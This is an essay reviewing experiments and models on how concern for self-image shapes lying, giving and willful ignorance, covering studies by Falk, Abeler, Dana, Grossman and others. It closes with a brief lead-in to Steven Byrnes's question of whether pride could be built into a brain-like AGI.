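Suppose the gift costs her 5 dollars more than it is worth to her, and the good news about herself is worth 2 dollars. If her choice is certain to count, she keeps the money, because giving would leave her 3 dollars worse off. If it counts one time in five, giving loses her only 1 dollar on average and still brings 2 dollars' worth of good news, so she gives. Less generous people also give at these odds, which makes the news less flattering, but Grossman's model still predicts that self-signalers give more as p, the probability that the choice counts, falls.

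For someone who wants to impress an outsider, the prediction depends on what the outsider learns:

- If the outsider sees the choice itself, the image gain works like N, and giving should rise as p falls.
- If the outsider learns of the choice only when it takes effect, the image gain shrinks in proportion to p, just as the cost does, and giving should stay the same.
- If the outsider sees only who ends up with the money, a low p gives selfish dictators cover, as in Andreoni and Bernheim's experiment, and giving should fall.

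Grossman found little evidence of self-signaling and stronger evidence of signaling to others. This null result is more informative than a positive one would have been, because the experimenter also sees each choice. A rise in giving at low p could have come from either self-signaling or signaling to the experimenter.

But a low p also makes selfishness easier to excuse, because a woman who keeps the money can tell herself that her choice probably didn't matter. *Actions and the Self* studies these two opposing effects in a game where one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to send back at various probabilities that the decision will count. If the effects are about equally strong, giving will not change with p, even among people who care a lot about self-image.

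### Looking at one's own face

Another approach is to make people pay more attention to themselves. Falk (2017), in *Facing Yourself*, offered 287 students in Bonn 8 euros each to have another person receive a painful but harmless electric shock. They decided alone in cubicles with closed curtains. Some saw a live video of their own face above the question, some saw a silent recording of a television newsreader, and some saw no video.

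| On the screen | Participants | Chose the shock |
|---|---|---|
| Own face | 95 | 54% |
| Newsreader | 98 | 68% |
| No video | 94 | 72% |

The newsreader video controlled for the possibility that a video might distract people or that a pair of eyes might make them feel watched. The own-face group still chose the shock 14 percentage points less often than the newsreader group (p = 0.036).

Falk takes the prediction from a model in which a moral person refuses the money if

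v·e − c/β + μ·(v − v̄) > 0

Here v is how much she cares about sparing others, e is the harm she prevents, and c is the money she gives up. β is less than 1 and makes immediate money feel more valuable than it is. v̄ is the average v in the population and also her estimate of her own v before she acts, and μ is how much she thinks about her image. Suppose e is 1, half of people have a v of 6, the other half have a v of 0, and the money feels worth 8. If μ is zero, even a moral person, with a v of 6, takes the money, since 6 is less than 8. Refusing raises her estimate of her own v from 3 to 6, so she refuses if 6 + 3μ is greater than 8, which means μ is above 2/3.

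The video was meant to raise μ but did not change what choosing the shock reveals, so the experiment only partly meets the second condition. People who look at themselves may also think harder about the victim, or about the rule against hurting others, without caring more about their image. The victims never learned why they received shocks, but the choices were not entirely secret, because the laboratory's computers recorded them. This happened in all three groups, so it cannot by itself explain the difference between them. The live camera might explain it if some participants doubted the assurance that nobody else could see the picture. The published version, *Facing yourself* (Falk 2021), added a condition with a mirror, which needs no camera, and again concluded that greater self-awareness makes people less willing to inflict pain.

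Falk expected people who see themselves to lie less too. *The Influence of Self and Social Image Concerns on Lying* (Bašić and Quercia, 2020) tested this with 531 people who rolled a die in secret and earned one euro less than the number they reported. Honest reports would average 3.5. Reports averaged 4.70 among people who watched a newsreader on a screen and 4.62 among people who watched their own faces, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A third group saw another participant on the screen, who could see them and their report but not the die. This group's reports averaged 4.34, significantly lower than those of the newsreader group.

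In a second experiment, 306 people rolled a virtual die during a video call with an experimenter, who watched all of them. Participants whose screens mainly showed the experimenter reported 3.99 on average, and those whose screens mainly showed themselves reported 4.40. Bašić and Quercia conclude that observation has more potential to reduce lying than self-awareness does.

That may be right, but their data are also consistent with a sizable self-image effect. The p-value for the own-face group, 0.63, implies a margin of error of roughly a third of a point around the difference of 0.08. Seeing their own faces could therefore have lowered people's reports by as much as 0.4, slightly more than the observer's estimated effect of 0.36. The video also made people only a little more self-focused. When they completed sentences afterwards, 46 percent of their answers were about themselves, compared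 with 43 percent in the newsreader group. The second experiment had no group that saw neither face, so it cannot show whether seeing oneself had any effect.

Bašić and Quercia also suggest that lying may have posed little threat to participants' self-image, because it took money only from an experimenter's research budget. Falk's participants, by contrast, had to decide whether to hurt somebody.

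### Letting buyers set the price

Customers who can pay whatever they like can be selfish without breaking any rule. In *Pay-What-You-Want, Identity and Self-Signaling in Markets*, Gneezy, Gneezy and colleagues (2012) offered souvenir photos this way to more than 54,000 riders at an amusement park and to passengers on sightseeing boats. They tested three offers on the boats, each on 20 cruises.

| Offer | Share who bought | Average price |
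|---|---|---|
| Ride photo, pay what you want | 8.4% | $0.92 |
| Ride photo, pay what you want, half to charity | 4.5% | $5.33 |
| Boat photo at $15 | 23% | $15.00 |
| Boat photo at $5 | 64% | $5.00 |
| Boat photo, pay what you want | 55% | $6.43 |

Both experiments' results are hard to explain if buyers care only about photos and money. Passengers willing to pay a fixed price of 5 dollars could have named that price themselves, yet fewer people bought when they could choose what to pay. At the park, adding a donation to sick children almost halved the number of buyers, though it should have made the photo more attractive. Gneezy and her co-authors suggest that people who wanted to pay less than they thought was right went without the photo to avoid feeling cheap, whereas they could pay a fixed price of 5 dollars without feeling that way.

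Buyers paid a member of staff, so it is hard to tell whether people were worried about feeling cheap or about looking cheap. At the park, the researchers also tried turning on the cashier's display so that people in line could see the amount, and this made no significant difference. Being seen by the people in line seems not to have mattered, but the cashier was always there. Naming a price is also awkward for someone who doesn't know what is normal, and some passengers may have walked on to avoid it.

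The third experiment took place at a buffet restaurant in Vienna where diners decide what to pay. Some of the 257 customers paid at the counter, and others put their money in an envelope and dropped it in a box. Among customers who were not told what others paid, those at the counter gave 4.66 euros on average, and those with envelopes gave 0.71 euros more. If diners had only wanted to impress the owner, they would have paid more at the counter. Gneezy and colleagues explain the result as a kind of overjustification, in which a diner who pays in front of the owner can attribute her payment to pressure, so she learns less from it about her own fairness.

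But the envelope changed more than who could see the payment. It came with 20 euros in change, which diners could have stolen, and some may have paid generously because the restaurant had trusted them. Diners also dropped a questionnaire coded with their table number into the same box, and their companions may have seen what they put in the envelope. The difference in payments shrank when the researchers controlled for customers' ages, and it disappeared among diners who heard that others had paid 6 euros on average. The researchers present the result only as evidence that an audience sometimes reduces payments.

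Small everyday donations show a similar pattern. In *Unobserved Altruism*, Savary and Goldsmith (2020) found that people were more willing to give modest amounts when the gift would be anonymous. Goldsmith told Vanderbilt University (2019) that choosing to donate "tells us something about ourselves", and public recognition presumably makes that message less clear. They also found that recognition discouraged giving less when it brought donors valuable social benefits. This is reasonable evidence that publicity can discourage giving, but not necessarily because of self-image. A person may avoid public credit for a two-dollar gift because she expects other people to find it ridiculous.

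Dubé, Luo and Fang (2015), in *Self-Signaling and Prosocial Behavior*, come closest to changing only what an act reveals about the person. In experiments, they offered mobile-phone customers a product together with a donation to charity and varied both the donation and the discount. Like pay for volunteers, a discount makes the purchase weaker evidence of the buyer's generosity, even to herself. A lower price should encourage people to buy, so if a deeper discount makes a purchase with a donation less appealing, the price cannot be the reason.

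Dubé and his co-authors found that demand did not consistently rise or fall, and that other theories of how rewards weaken motivation could not explain this pattern. Customers also said they felt less good about themselves when a large donation came with a large discount. The purchases were not secret, since the seller knew who had bought, but few people buy something on a phone to impress the seller.

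### Lies that nobody can prove

Researchers have more evidence about private lies than about any other private misdeed. In the usual task, a person rolls a die or tosses a coin in private and receives more money for reporting a higher result. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond (2016), in *Preferences for Truth-telling*, combined 90 such studies, with 44,390 people in 47 countries. On a scale where 0 is the average payoff if everyone reports honestly and 1 is the payoff if everyone claims the maximum, the average was 0.234. For a die that pays 1 to 6 dollars, this corresponds to an average claim of about 4.1 dollars, compared with 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone claimed the maximum. Raising the stakes from a few cents to 50 dollars hardly changed the result, and people who repeated the task claimed less.

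People may show this restraint because they want to seem honest to the experimenter, not because they care about self-image or even about honesty. Nobody could prove that a given person had lied, but the experimenter could usually see her report, and a six looks more suspicious than a three. Bašić and Quercia described the task to 100 people near the university in Bonn, who thought higher reports were more likely to be lies and were less willing to lend money to someone who made one. Abeler and his co-authors ran new experiments to distinguish a wish to be honest from a wish to seem honest.

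In one of them, people drew a chip worth 4 or 10 pounds from an envelope, put it back and wrote down its value. The experimenters varied how many of the chips were worth 10 pounds. The last two rows of this table assume that nobody who drew a 10 claimed a 4.

| | 10% of chips worth £10 | 60% of chips worth £10 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 146 | 328 |
| Expected to draw a 4 | 131 | 131 |
| Reported a 4 | 80 | 43 |
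| Liars among those who drew a 4 | 39% | 67% |
| Liars among those who reported a 10 | 77% | 31% |

In both groups, the lie earns 6 pounds and contradicts the same fact, so someone who cared only about being honest would behave the same way in each. But a claim of 10 was more suspicious when such chips were rare. More than three quarters of the people who claimed one were then lying, compared with fewer than a third when the chips were common. More people lied when lying was less suspicious, which suggests that they wanted to seem honest.

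Another possible motive is a dislike of earning less than others, since more people earn 10 pounds when the good chips are common. If so, people should also claim a 10 more often when they expect more of the others to claim one. A separate exercise raised participants' average guess about how many others had claimed a 10 from 41 to 62 percent, but their own claims did not rise (55 percent claimed a 10 in the low-guess group and 49 percent in the high-guess group).

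Abeler and his co-authors also compared 155 people who drew a chip by hand with 133 who drew one on a computer that recorded the number. Participants in the computer group sat wherever they liked, took their pay from an envelope of coins and left without meeting anyone. The researchers could later see that someone at a particular desk had lied, but not who. People in this group claimed considerably less. This may be partly because pocketing an unearned coin feels more like theft than writing down a false number. Apart from that, people seem to care about being seen to lie even when the observer doesn't know who they are.

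A wish to seem honest is not enough to explain the die-roll results, however. If it were the only motive, the models would often have everyone make the same report, whatever they rolled, and this never happens. Only two of the models the economists compared survived all the tests, and both combine the wish to seem honest with a cost of lying that does not depend on an audience. In a simple version of one of them, a person's utility is

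U = r − 3·L − θ·Λ(r)

- r is the number she reports, which is also her pay.
- L is 1 if she lies and 0 if she doesn't, so a lie costs her 3 whatever its size.
- Λ(r) is the share of liars among people who report r.
- θ is how much she minds that suspicion, and it varies evenly from 0 to 12 across people.

In equilibrium, 37 percent of people who report a 6 are lying, as are 15 percent of those who report a 5. Nobody who reports a lower number is lying. Someone who rolled a 1 claims a 6 if her θ is below about 4.5. If it is between 4.5 and 6.6, she claims a 5, because that looks more honest. If it is above 6.6, she reports the 1.

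With these numbers, about 13 percent of people lie. If nobody could see the reports, θ would not matter, and the 33 percent who rolled a 1 or a 2 would lie, since only they could gain more than 3. If lying had no internal cost either, the 83 percent who did not roll a 6 would all lie. Abeler and his co-authors chose the numbers to illustrate the model rather than to measure the two motives, but the example shows that an internal cost can prevent many lies while people still lie when the gain is large enough.

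Self-image is one possible source of that internal cost. Abeler and colleagues also list moral or religious conviction, the sense that society disapproves of lying, and reluctance to defy whoever asked for the truth. They use the cost to represent self-image on the assumption that a person remembers both her roll and her report. If she forgot the roll, she would later have to judge herself by the report alone, as an outsider does, but she is unlikely to forget it within a few minutes.

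Partial lies seem to come at least partly from a wish to look honest to others, though they once seemed to be clearer evidence of self-image. Someone who rolled a 1 and claims a 5 gives up money by not claiming the highest number, perhaps because a modest lie is easier to live with. But *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) found that more people lied partially when the experimenter could not see the true number, and when the highest number was less likely. A modest lie cannot make someone look honest if the experimenter knows the truth, and claiming a rare top prize attracts suspicion. If partial lies only protected self-image, it should not matter whether the experimenter knew the number.

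Yet some people still lie only partially when the truth is visible. In the coin experiment, about 40 percent of the liars claimed less than the maximum, although the simple model above predicts that all of them would claim it. They may have felt worse about bigger lies, or they may have wanted the researchers to think that the unknown person at that desk was only slightly dishonest.

### How much cheating a good self-image allows

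The best-known theory of private dishonesty is self-concept maintenance, which Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed in 2008. In this theory, people weigh the gains from cheating against the wish to keep thinking of themselves as honest, so they cheat a little. In their experiments, participants solved number puzzles, received the correct answers, reported how many they had got right and destroyed their answer sheets.

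The most famous of these experiments added a moral reminder. Before the puzzles, some participants tried to recall the Ten Commandments and others tried to recall ten books they had read at school. Those who tried to recall the commandments claimed fewer correct answers. Mazar and her co-authors took this to mean that thinking about morality makes it harder for people to cheat and still feel honest. In 2018 a large group of laboratories jointly repeated the experiment, following the same plan, and found no such effect. Bašić and Quercia cite this replication, along with their own result, as failing to find support for a role of self-image in lying.

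The failed replication removes the theory's most direct evidence. The reminder was well suited to a clean test because it changed neither the money at stake nor the chance of being caught. But it also reminded people of rules, so even a successful replication would not have shown whether they were protecting their self-image or obeying the rules. The theory could still be right, since reciting a list may not make people think about their own honesty.

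The theory's broader claim, that most people cheat less than they could, has held up well, but it isn't specific to self-image, and self-image theories disagree about it. By Prelec and Bodner's reasoning about the collection plate, even a small theft makes a person a thief in her own eyes, so people who care about their self-image should steal either nothing or a lot. According to self-concept maintenance, stealing the first dollar does little harm to self-image, so they should steal a little. Either pattern could count as evidence for self-image unless researchers separately measure how much people think an act reveals about them.

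The die-roll task may also be poorly suited to testing this theory. Abeler and his co-authors point out that a person who misreports a die roll knows she lied, while outside the laboratory people can often more easily find a story that lets them still see themselves as honest. Someone padding an expense claim, for example, can half believe that the taxi cost more. If self-image limits lying to what people can explain away with such stories, die-roll experiments will mostly miss its effect.

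### Habit, warm glow, rules and doubts about privacy

Some participants may not trust a promise of secrecy. A researcher could measure how much this matters by making the secrecy more obvious in steps, from a written promise to a sealed envelope to a shared jar. If honesty keeps falling, doubt explains much of it, but any honesty that remains after the decline levels off has another cause. Abeler and his co-authors made one such comparison by having 69 people do the computer draw without the anonymous coin procedure. Fewer of them lied, but the difference could have been due to chance.

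Habit is another possible explanation, because people who tell the truth all day in front of others may continue to do so when they are alone. Such a habit should weaken as they notice that nothing happens to liars, or as the money grows. Neither repetition nor higher stakes had this effect in the die-roll studies. This is evidence against habit, but an hour of dice and a prize of 50 dollars are a weak test of a habit formed over decades.

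To rule out warm glow, a researcher can keep the gift the same but give the donor a second explanation for it that only the donor knows about. This should not affect a fixed pleasure in giving, but it leaves someone who gives for self-image with less reason to give. The phone discounts worked roughly this way. Some economists, such as Grossman and Levy, would not call warm glow a rival explanation, because they count self-image as part of it.

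Rule-following is harder to exclude. A woman who thinks "I don't lie" may be stating a rule she obeys or describing the person she wants to be. An experiment could separate the two by changing what participants will later remember. They could take their winnings from a shared jar, and half of them could take home a card on which they had written both the true number and the number they claimed. The card doesn't change the rule against lying, but a lasting record should make people more honest if they are honest for the sake of what they will later believe about themselves. Participants would have to write the card in a private code, because they might otherwise worry that their families would find it.

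### Self-image as a separate motive

There is strong evidence that something internal restrains people from lying, because a wish to seem honest cannot explain how they report die rolls. The evidence that this restraint is concern for self-image is much weaker. The best of it comes from Falk's experiment and the phone discounts, but neither fully rules out other explanations. Grossman's experiment, the die-roll reports people made while seeing their own faces, and the failed replication of the moral reminder all count against the self-image explanation, but each could have missed a real effect. Bašić and Quercia compared social image and self-image directly and found that drawing people's attention to an observer reduced lying more than drawing their attention to themselves.

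The favorable results come mostly from choices that hurt or help a particular person or cause, and most of the unfavorable ones come from lies at an experimenter's expense. Self-image may therefore matter mainly when there is a victim or a beneficiary. But Grossman's result does not fit this pattern, and it is easy to find a pattern in a handful of experiments after seeing the results. Repeating Falk's experiment with a lie that takes money from another participant would test the idea. If self-image matters only when the harm is vivid, it would do little to prevent tax evasion or falsified records, where the victims are distant and each loses almost nothing.

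## How people keep a good self-image without the good deed

People judging themselves have more control over the evidence than an observer, who has to rely on whatever he happens to see. They can avoid finding out whom their choice would hurt, or leave before anyone asks them for help. Afterwards they can forget what they did or settle on a flattering account of it. A self-image motive restrains them only to the extent that they avoid these strategies.

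### Choosing not to know

In *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), a dictator chose between option A, which paid her 6 dollars, and option B, which paid her 5. The other player's payoff depended on which of two games they were in.

| Dictator's choice | Dictator receives | Other player receives if interests conflict | Other player receives if interests agree |
|---|---|---|---|
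| A | $6 | $1 | $5 |
| B | $5 | $5 | $1 |

In the baseline group, 19 dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the other player's, and 74 percent of them chose B. Another 32 dictators knew only that the two games were equally likely. They could click a button for free to find out which one they were in, and the other player would never learn whether they had clicked. Forty-four percent did not click. When interests did conflict, only 37 percent of this second group chose B. Three quarters of those who had clicked chose it, but nobody who hadn't clicked did.

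A dictator who would give up 1 dollar so that someone else gets 4 more should click the button, because clicking is free and might show her that B is the better choice. Only a selfish dictator has no reason to click, so at most about 26 percent should have stayed ignorant, but 44 percent did. With groups this small, the difference could be chance, but many later studies found the same pattern.

Moral wiggle room is any feature of a situation that lets people act selfishly without concluding that they are selfish. Sharing responsibility can also provide it. Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006) describes another treatment from the same paper, in which two dictators chose together and the third player lost out only if both chose selfishly. Under this rule, each dictator was much more likely to choose selfishly. Dana and his co-authors concluded that many people are fair mainly because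 they dislike appearing unfair, "either to themselves or others", but this does not settle which audience matters.

### Why ignorance works as an excuse

A dictator who doesn't click knows that she chose not to, and she could hold that against herself. Grossman and van der Weele (2013), in *Self-Image and Strategic Ignorance in Moral Dilemmas*, show that ignorance can protect her self-image anyway. In notation close to that of the earlier models, she maximizes

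U = a·(v·W − c) − k·I + λ·E(v | what she did and what she knew)

- a is 1 if she does the good deed and 0 if she doesn't, and c is what it costs her.
- W is what the deed is worth to others. It is w with probability p, and otherwise 0.
- I is 1 if she finds out W before acting, and k is the price of finding out.
- v is her altruism and λ is the weight she puts on self-image.

In an invented example, a deed costs 27 dollars and has an even chance of being worth 30 dollars to someone else. Otherwise it does no good. Looking is free. One person in five is selfish (v = 0) and doesn't care about self-image either, and half of these people look out of curiosity. Three in five are moderate (v = 0.7), and one in five is generous (v = 1). For the moderate and the generous, λ is 10 dollars. In one equilibrium, the generous look and the moderate don't.

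| What a person does | Who does this | Average v | Worth in self-image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks, sees that the deed would help, does it | The generous | 1 | $10.00 |
| Looks, sees that it would do no good, keeps the money | The generous and the curious selfish | 0.67 | $6.67 |
| Doesn't look, keeps the money | The moderate and the other selfish people | 0.6 | $6.00 |
| Looks, sees that the deed would help, keeps the money | The curious selfish | 0 | $0 |

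A moderate person compares three plans:

1. If she doesn't look, she has a self-image worth 6 dollars. This is slightly below the 6.20 she started with, because average altruism is 0.62.
2. If she looks and helps when it would do good, the deed costs her 27 dollars and is worth 0.7 × 30 = 21 to her, a loss of 6. The plan is worth 0.5 × (10 − 6) + 0.5 × 6.67 = 5.33.
3. If she looks and keeps the money either way, the plan is worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6.67 = 3.33.

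So she doesn't look. This hurts her self-image a little, because some selfish people also avoid looking, but most people who avoid it are moderate. Looking and then refusing to help would hurt it more, because only a selfish person would do that. She can also tell herself truthfully that she would have helped if she had known, because helping would then have been worth 10 − 6 = 4 dollars to her and refusing would have been worth nothing. The published version, *Self-image and willful ignorance in social decisions* (2017), bases the excuse mainly on this counterfactual.

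The option to stay ignorant can greatly reduce the number of people who do the good deed. If everyone in the example had to know that the deed would help, there would be an equilibrium in which the moderate and the generous, together 80 percent of people, do it. When people can avoid knowing, only the generous 20 percent do it.

Moderate people avoid looking partly because some selfish people look out of curiosity, which makes looking less flattering. If no selfish people looked, moderate people would want to look too. Their choice also depends on what people think ignorance means. The example has a second equilibrium in which only selfish people don't look. Not looking then reflects as badly on a person as refusing to help, so everyone who cares about self-image looks. The model does not predict which equilibrium a real group will reach.

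Grossman and van der Weele tested the theory in two experiments. In Santa Barbara, 54 percent of dictators stayed ignorant when they could find out which of two games they were playing before choosing. Other dictators had to state what they would do in each game, and could look at the same time. Only 26 percent of them stayed ignorant, although looking could no longer improve their choice. People who care only about outcomes should look more often when it can improve their choice. On the self-image account, a dictator who has already said what she would do in a conflict can no longer protect her self-image by not looking, so she can give in to her curiosity.

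In a Frankfurt experiment, 33 dictators had to pay half a euro to stay ignorant, and 12 percent of them did. Someone who cares only about outcomes would never pay to know less. When ignorance was free, eleven people chose it. Three of them said they wanted to avoid a bad conscience, and two said they wanted to avoid "having to be nice".

### How much ignorance is due to self-image

*Ignorance by Choice* (Vu and colleagues, 2023) combined 22 studies of this kind, with a total of 6,531 participants. On average, 40 percent of participants avoided information they could easily have had. Being able to avoid it lowered the share of altruistic choices by 15.6 percentage points, from about 55 to 39 percent.

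Some of the people who didn't click may just have overlooked the button. In Scientific American's *Why Some People Choose Not to Know*, Linh Vu and Margarita Leib argue that carelessness can't be the whole explanation, because people who chose to look were 7 percentage points more likely to be altruistic than people who received the information without asking. If looking were random, the two groups should behave alike. This is good evidence that ignorance isn't random, but weaker evidence that people stay ignorant to protect their self-image. Someone who will take the 6 dollars whatever she finds out has no reason to click, even if she doesn't care about her self-image.

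Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, measured the role of image more directly. They ran the game with the usual payoffs, and again with the dictator's payoff going to a third person. In the second version the dictator gains nothing by being selfish and so needs no excuse, but she may still avoid the information out of laziness or confusion. Across four studies, 62 to 72 percent of dictators avoided the information in the usual game, and 41 to 55 percent did so when their own money was not at stake. Exley and Kessler conclude that image explains at most 19 to 34 percent of the avoidance.

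If that share also held for the 40 percent in the meta-analysis, about 8 to 14 people in 100 would stay ignorant to protect their image. The 12 percent who paid for ignorance in Frankfurt fall in this range, but the samples are too different for the match to mean much.

Careless avoidance and motivated avoidance can also overlap. In *Willful inattention*, Orquin, Pittarello and colleagues describe people who pay less attention to information because they would rather not see it. Most of this inattention should fall under image concerns in Exley and Kessler's comparison, since the motive for it disappears when the money goes to someone else.

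Small changes to the game can greatly affect how many people choose to stay ignorant. In *Identity as Self-Image*, Bénabou and Henkel (2025) review an experiment by Grossman in which ignorance fell when dictators had to choose between knowing and not knowing, and almost vanished when they had to ask specifically not to know. Bénabou and Henkel argue that people find it harder to feel altruistic after actively refusing to find out. That may explain part of the effect, but Exley and Kessler found that requiring an active choice cut avoidance from 45 to 20 percent even among people deciding for others, who had no selfishness to hide. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from making people notice the decision.

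Even a small price changes how many people avoid information. Serra-Garcia and Szech, whose study Bénabou and Henkel also describe, gave people an envelope that was equally likely to hold a 10-dollar donation to charity or nothing. People could take about 2.50 dollars for themselves or donate whatever the envelope held. When both opening the envelope and leaving it closed were free, slightly fewer than half left it closed. About 30 percent did so if leaving it closed cost 10 cents, and about 70 percent if opening it cost 10 cents. So most people have only a weak preference about knowing what the envelope holds.

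### When looking is the bad sign

People sometimes distrust those who check the exact payoffs before choosing. Capraro and Kuilder (2015), in *To know or not to know?*, told participants that one option was fair and that another favored them at someone else's expense, then asked whether they wanted to see the exact amounts. About 10 percent declined. Observers, who earned money for correct guesses, overestimated by 23 percentage points how many of those who looked would choose selfishly. People who looked were no more selfish than people who were simply told the amounts.

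This result seems to contradict the studies in which ignorance goes with selfishness because different information was hidden. Dana's dictators knew what each option paid them and could find out whether their choice would hurt someone. Capraro and Kuilder's participants already knew which choice would hurt someone, so by looking they mainly learned how much the fair choice would cost them. A friend seems more considerate if he asks how badly you need a loan than if he first works out what it will cost him. In the earlier example of a taboo, the developer's envelope stayed sealed for the same reason.

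People also disagree about what looking into the consequences before deciding whether to help shows about a person's generosity. In a second experiment, participants predicted how much others would give away, knowing only whether those others said they usually look. 54 percent expected more generosity from people who don't look, and 26 percent expected less. The majority were right, since people who said they looked more gave less. Someone who judges herself by such signs could reasonably find either habit reassuring, which gives her some freedom to choose the more convenient interpretation.

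### Exit, excuses and stories

A person who would feel obliged to give can also avoid the situation. Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) offered dictators a choice between dividing 10 dollars and leaving with 9, in which case the other player would never hear about the game. According to Bénabou and Henkel, about 28 percent left. Someone who wants only money should stay and keep all 10 dollars, while someone who cares about the other player should stay and give her at least 1. Paying a dollar to leave makes sense only for a person who would be uncomfortable keeping everything but would rather not give.

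People who don't avoid the decision may use uncertainty as an excuse not to give. In a study of charitable giving, Christine Exley (2016) had people evaluate risky payments to themselves and to a charity. They treated the two kinds of risk much alike unless they had to choose between themselves and the charity, in which case they became more averse to risk for the charity and less averse to risk for themselves. A person can therefore feel prudent when she declines to give because the charity might waste the money, even though she would accept a similar risk in a gamble of her own.

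A related experiment by Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) had people advise clients on investments. One investment paid the adviser a commission but was worse for the client. Advisers recommended it more often if they learned about the commission before evaluating the investments than if they learned about it afterwards. The order mattered only when the risks left some room for a favorable interpretation. The commission was the same in both cases, so greed alone can't explain the difference.

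People can also tell themselves that the harm is small. Bénabou, Falk and Tirole (2018), in *Narratives, Imperatives, and Moral Reasoning*, call such stories narratives. In Falk's formula for the electric-shock experiment, suppose a moral person has a v of 6, the average v is 3, and the money feels worth 8. If the weight on self-image, μ, is 1, she refuses the money, because 6 + 3 is greater than 8. If someone persuades her that the shock does only half as much harm, refusing is worth at most 3 + 3 = 6, and she takes the money. Her opinion of herself doesn't suffer, because moral people also take the money at that level of harm, so taking it reveals nothing about whether she is moral.

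Bénabou and Henkel report evidence of such stories among investors. Bosch-Rosa, Gietl and Heinemann (2024) let some participants invest in a risky project whose losses fell partly on others. These participants rated the project's chances higher than participants who had the same information but bore the full loss, even though accurate estimates earned them more. The added optimism accounted for about a third of the extra risk they took. Estimates were not significantly distorted when the investor was protected from losses but nobody else had to bear them, so ordinary wishful thinking about profits is an unlikely cause. In a further experiment where others also shared the gains, the distortion appeared only among people who had earlier given money away in a dictator game. This may be because people who are content to be selfish don't need such a story.

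### Memory and moral credit

People can forget why they acted, as in Bénabou and Tirole's account of self-signaling, and they can also misremember what they did in ways that flatter them. In *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, Ryan Carlson and colleagues (2020) asked people to recall how much they had given in an earlier dictator game and paid them for accuracy. Participants tended to remember giving more than they had. This happened mainly among those who had given less than they themselves considered fair, whether their standard was high or low, a pattern that ordinary forgetting would not produce.

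Moral licensing is the use of a past good deed as permission for a later bad one. It follows from models of self-image because a selfish act lowers a person's opinion of herself less when she remembers being generous. In the earlier example of generous and less generous givers, a refusal lowers a woman's belief that she is generous from 50 to 20 percent if she starts at even odds, but only from 98.5 to 94 percent if she remembers three gifts.

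The evidence that feeling moral makes people less generous is mixed. In a study by Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), people who had written about their own good traits donated less afterwards. Blanken and colleagues (2014) failed to replicate the findings in three attempts, one with 940 people. These experiments are a limited test, because writing about one's virtues is not a close match for doing a good deed. The American Council on Science and Health's *Willful Ignorance* notes that in the meta-analysis by Vu and colleagues, people became less altruistic when they repeated the task, possibly because their earlier generosity served as an excuse. Boredom or growing familiarity with the game could have the same effect. Theory doesn't settle the matter either, since Bénabou and Tirole's treadmill effect implies that people who have invested in a good identity will keep investing in it.

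### Fooling others and fooling oneself

Most of these behaviors could also be attempts to look good to other people. One way to test this is to remove that audience and see whether the evasion continues.

In a game run by Dana, Cain and Dawes, some dictators gave up a dollar to leave. Almost nobody did so in a second version, where the other player would never know that any money came from a dictator, whether or not the dictator stayed. Those who paid to leave seem to have been worried about what the other player would think, since their opinion of themselves was equally at stake in both versions.

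Willful ignorance also persisted when choices were anonymous. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Larson and Capra (2009) repeated Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment with 54 students, using paper folders and cash envelopes so that even the experimenters would not know who had chosen what. Looking and not looking both meant opening a folder, so neither took more effort. Of the dictators who could avoid learning the recipient's payoff, 53 percent did. When interests conflicted, 78 percent chose fairly if they had to know the payoff, compared with 22 percent if they could avoid knowing it.

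This is the best evidence that people stay ignorant to protect their self-image, though the secrecy was imperfect. Dictators in the group that had to know were instructed to sign for the amount they took, using a student or Social Security number. The design also did not separate the effect of self-image from that of the confusion that Exley and Kessler found. Some people also seem to care what experimenters think. In Frankfurt, three dictators who had looked and then chosen selfishly claimed in a questionnaire that they had never looked.

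Bénabou and Henkel describe a field experiment in which Adena and Huck (2020) asked people booking opera tickets to donate to disadvantaged children. Some could decline only by ticking "No, thank you" or "I have donated already", while others could simply continue. The second group donated less. The opera house knew who had donated in either case, so reputation can't explain the difference. Bénabou and Henkel suggest that an explicit refusal is harder to forget. But having to tick a box also forces people to read the request, and the experiment can't separate these two explanations.

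Another test is whether people act on the flattering belief when a mistake would cost them money. Someone who only wants to mislead others should privately keep track of the truth. Some of Gneezy and Saccardo's advisers did not, since those who had learned about the commission first were also more likely to choose the commissioned investment for themselves when the risks left room for interpretation. The studies of investors and of memory apply the same test by paying participants for accuracy. These tests show that people were deceiving themselves, but not that they did so only for their own benefit. Bénabou and Henkel describe two experiments in which participants who expected to have to persuade someone of their ability became more confident of it beforehand, which made them more persuasive.

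### People who look anyway

In the meta-analysis, 60 percent of participants found out what their choice would do to the other person. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) compares 14 published studies in which between 16 and 73 percent of participants stayed ignorant. It also cites studies in Norway, and others of donations and of trust between players, that found no such effect. In Frankfurt, about 31 percent of those who looked and gave a clear reason mentioned fairness.

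Some people even avoid information to make themselves behave better. Grossman and Hua cite two experiments in which a few participants avoided learning their own payoffs, apparently so that they would not be tempted to be less generous. They describe this behavior as rare and fragile, and small changes to the experiment often remove it.

People can also judge themselves too harshly. Clinicians use the term scrupulosity for a form of obsessive-compulsive disorder in which people fear that they have sinned or lied when nobody around them would think so. Excuses do little for a person who judges herself as strictly as Prelec and Bodner's compulsive handwasher, and she may check and confess far more than any observer would ask. Dictator games are poorly suited to identifying such people, because in a typical game even a person with a severe conscience can satisfy it by clicking a button and giving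 up a dollar.

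## Pride as a motive for a brain-like AGI

Economists mostly assume that people want to think well of themselves. Steven Byrnes, a physicist by training who researches AI safety at Astera, asks how a brain produces that wish and whether programmers could give something like it to a brain-like AGI. This hypothetical artificial general intelligence would invent technologies and run long projects by learning roughly as the human brain does. It is not a large language model like those behind today's chatbots. Byrnes thinks those models get their abilities mainly from imitating people and will not become AGI.

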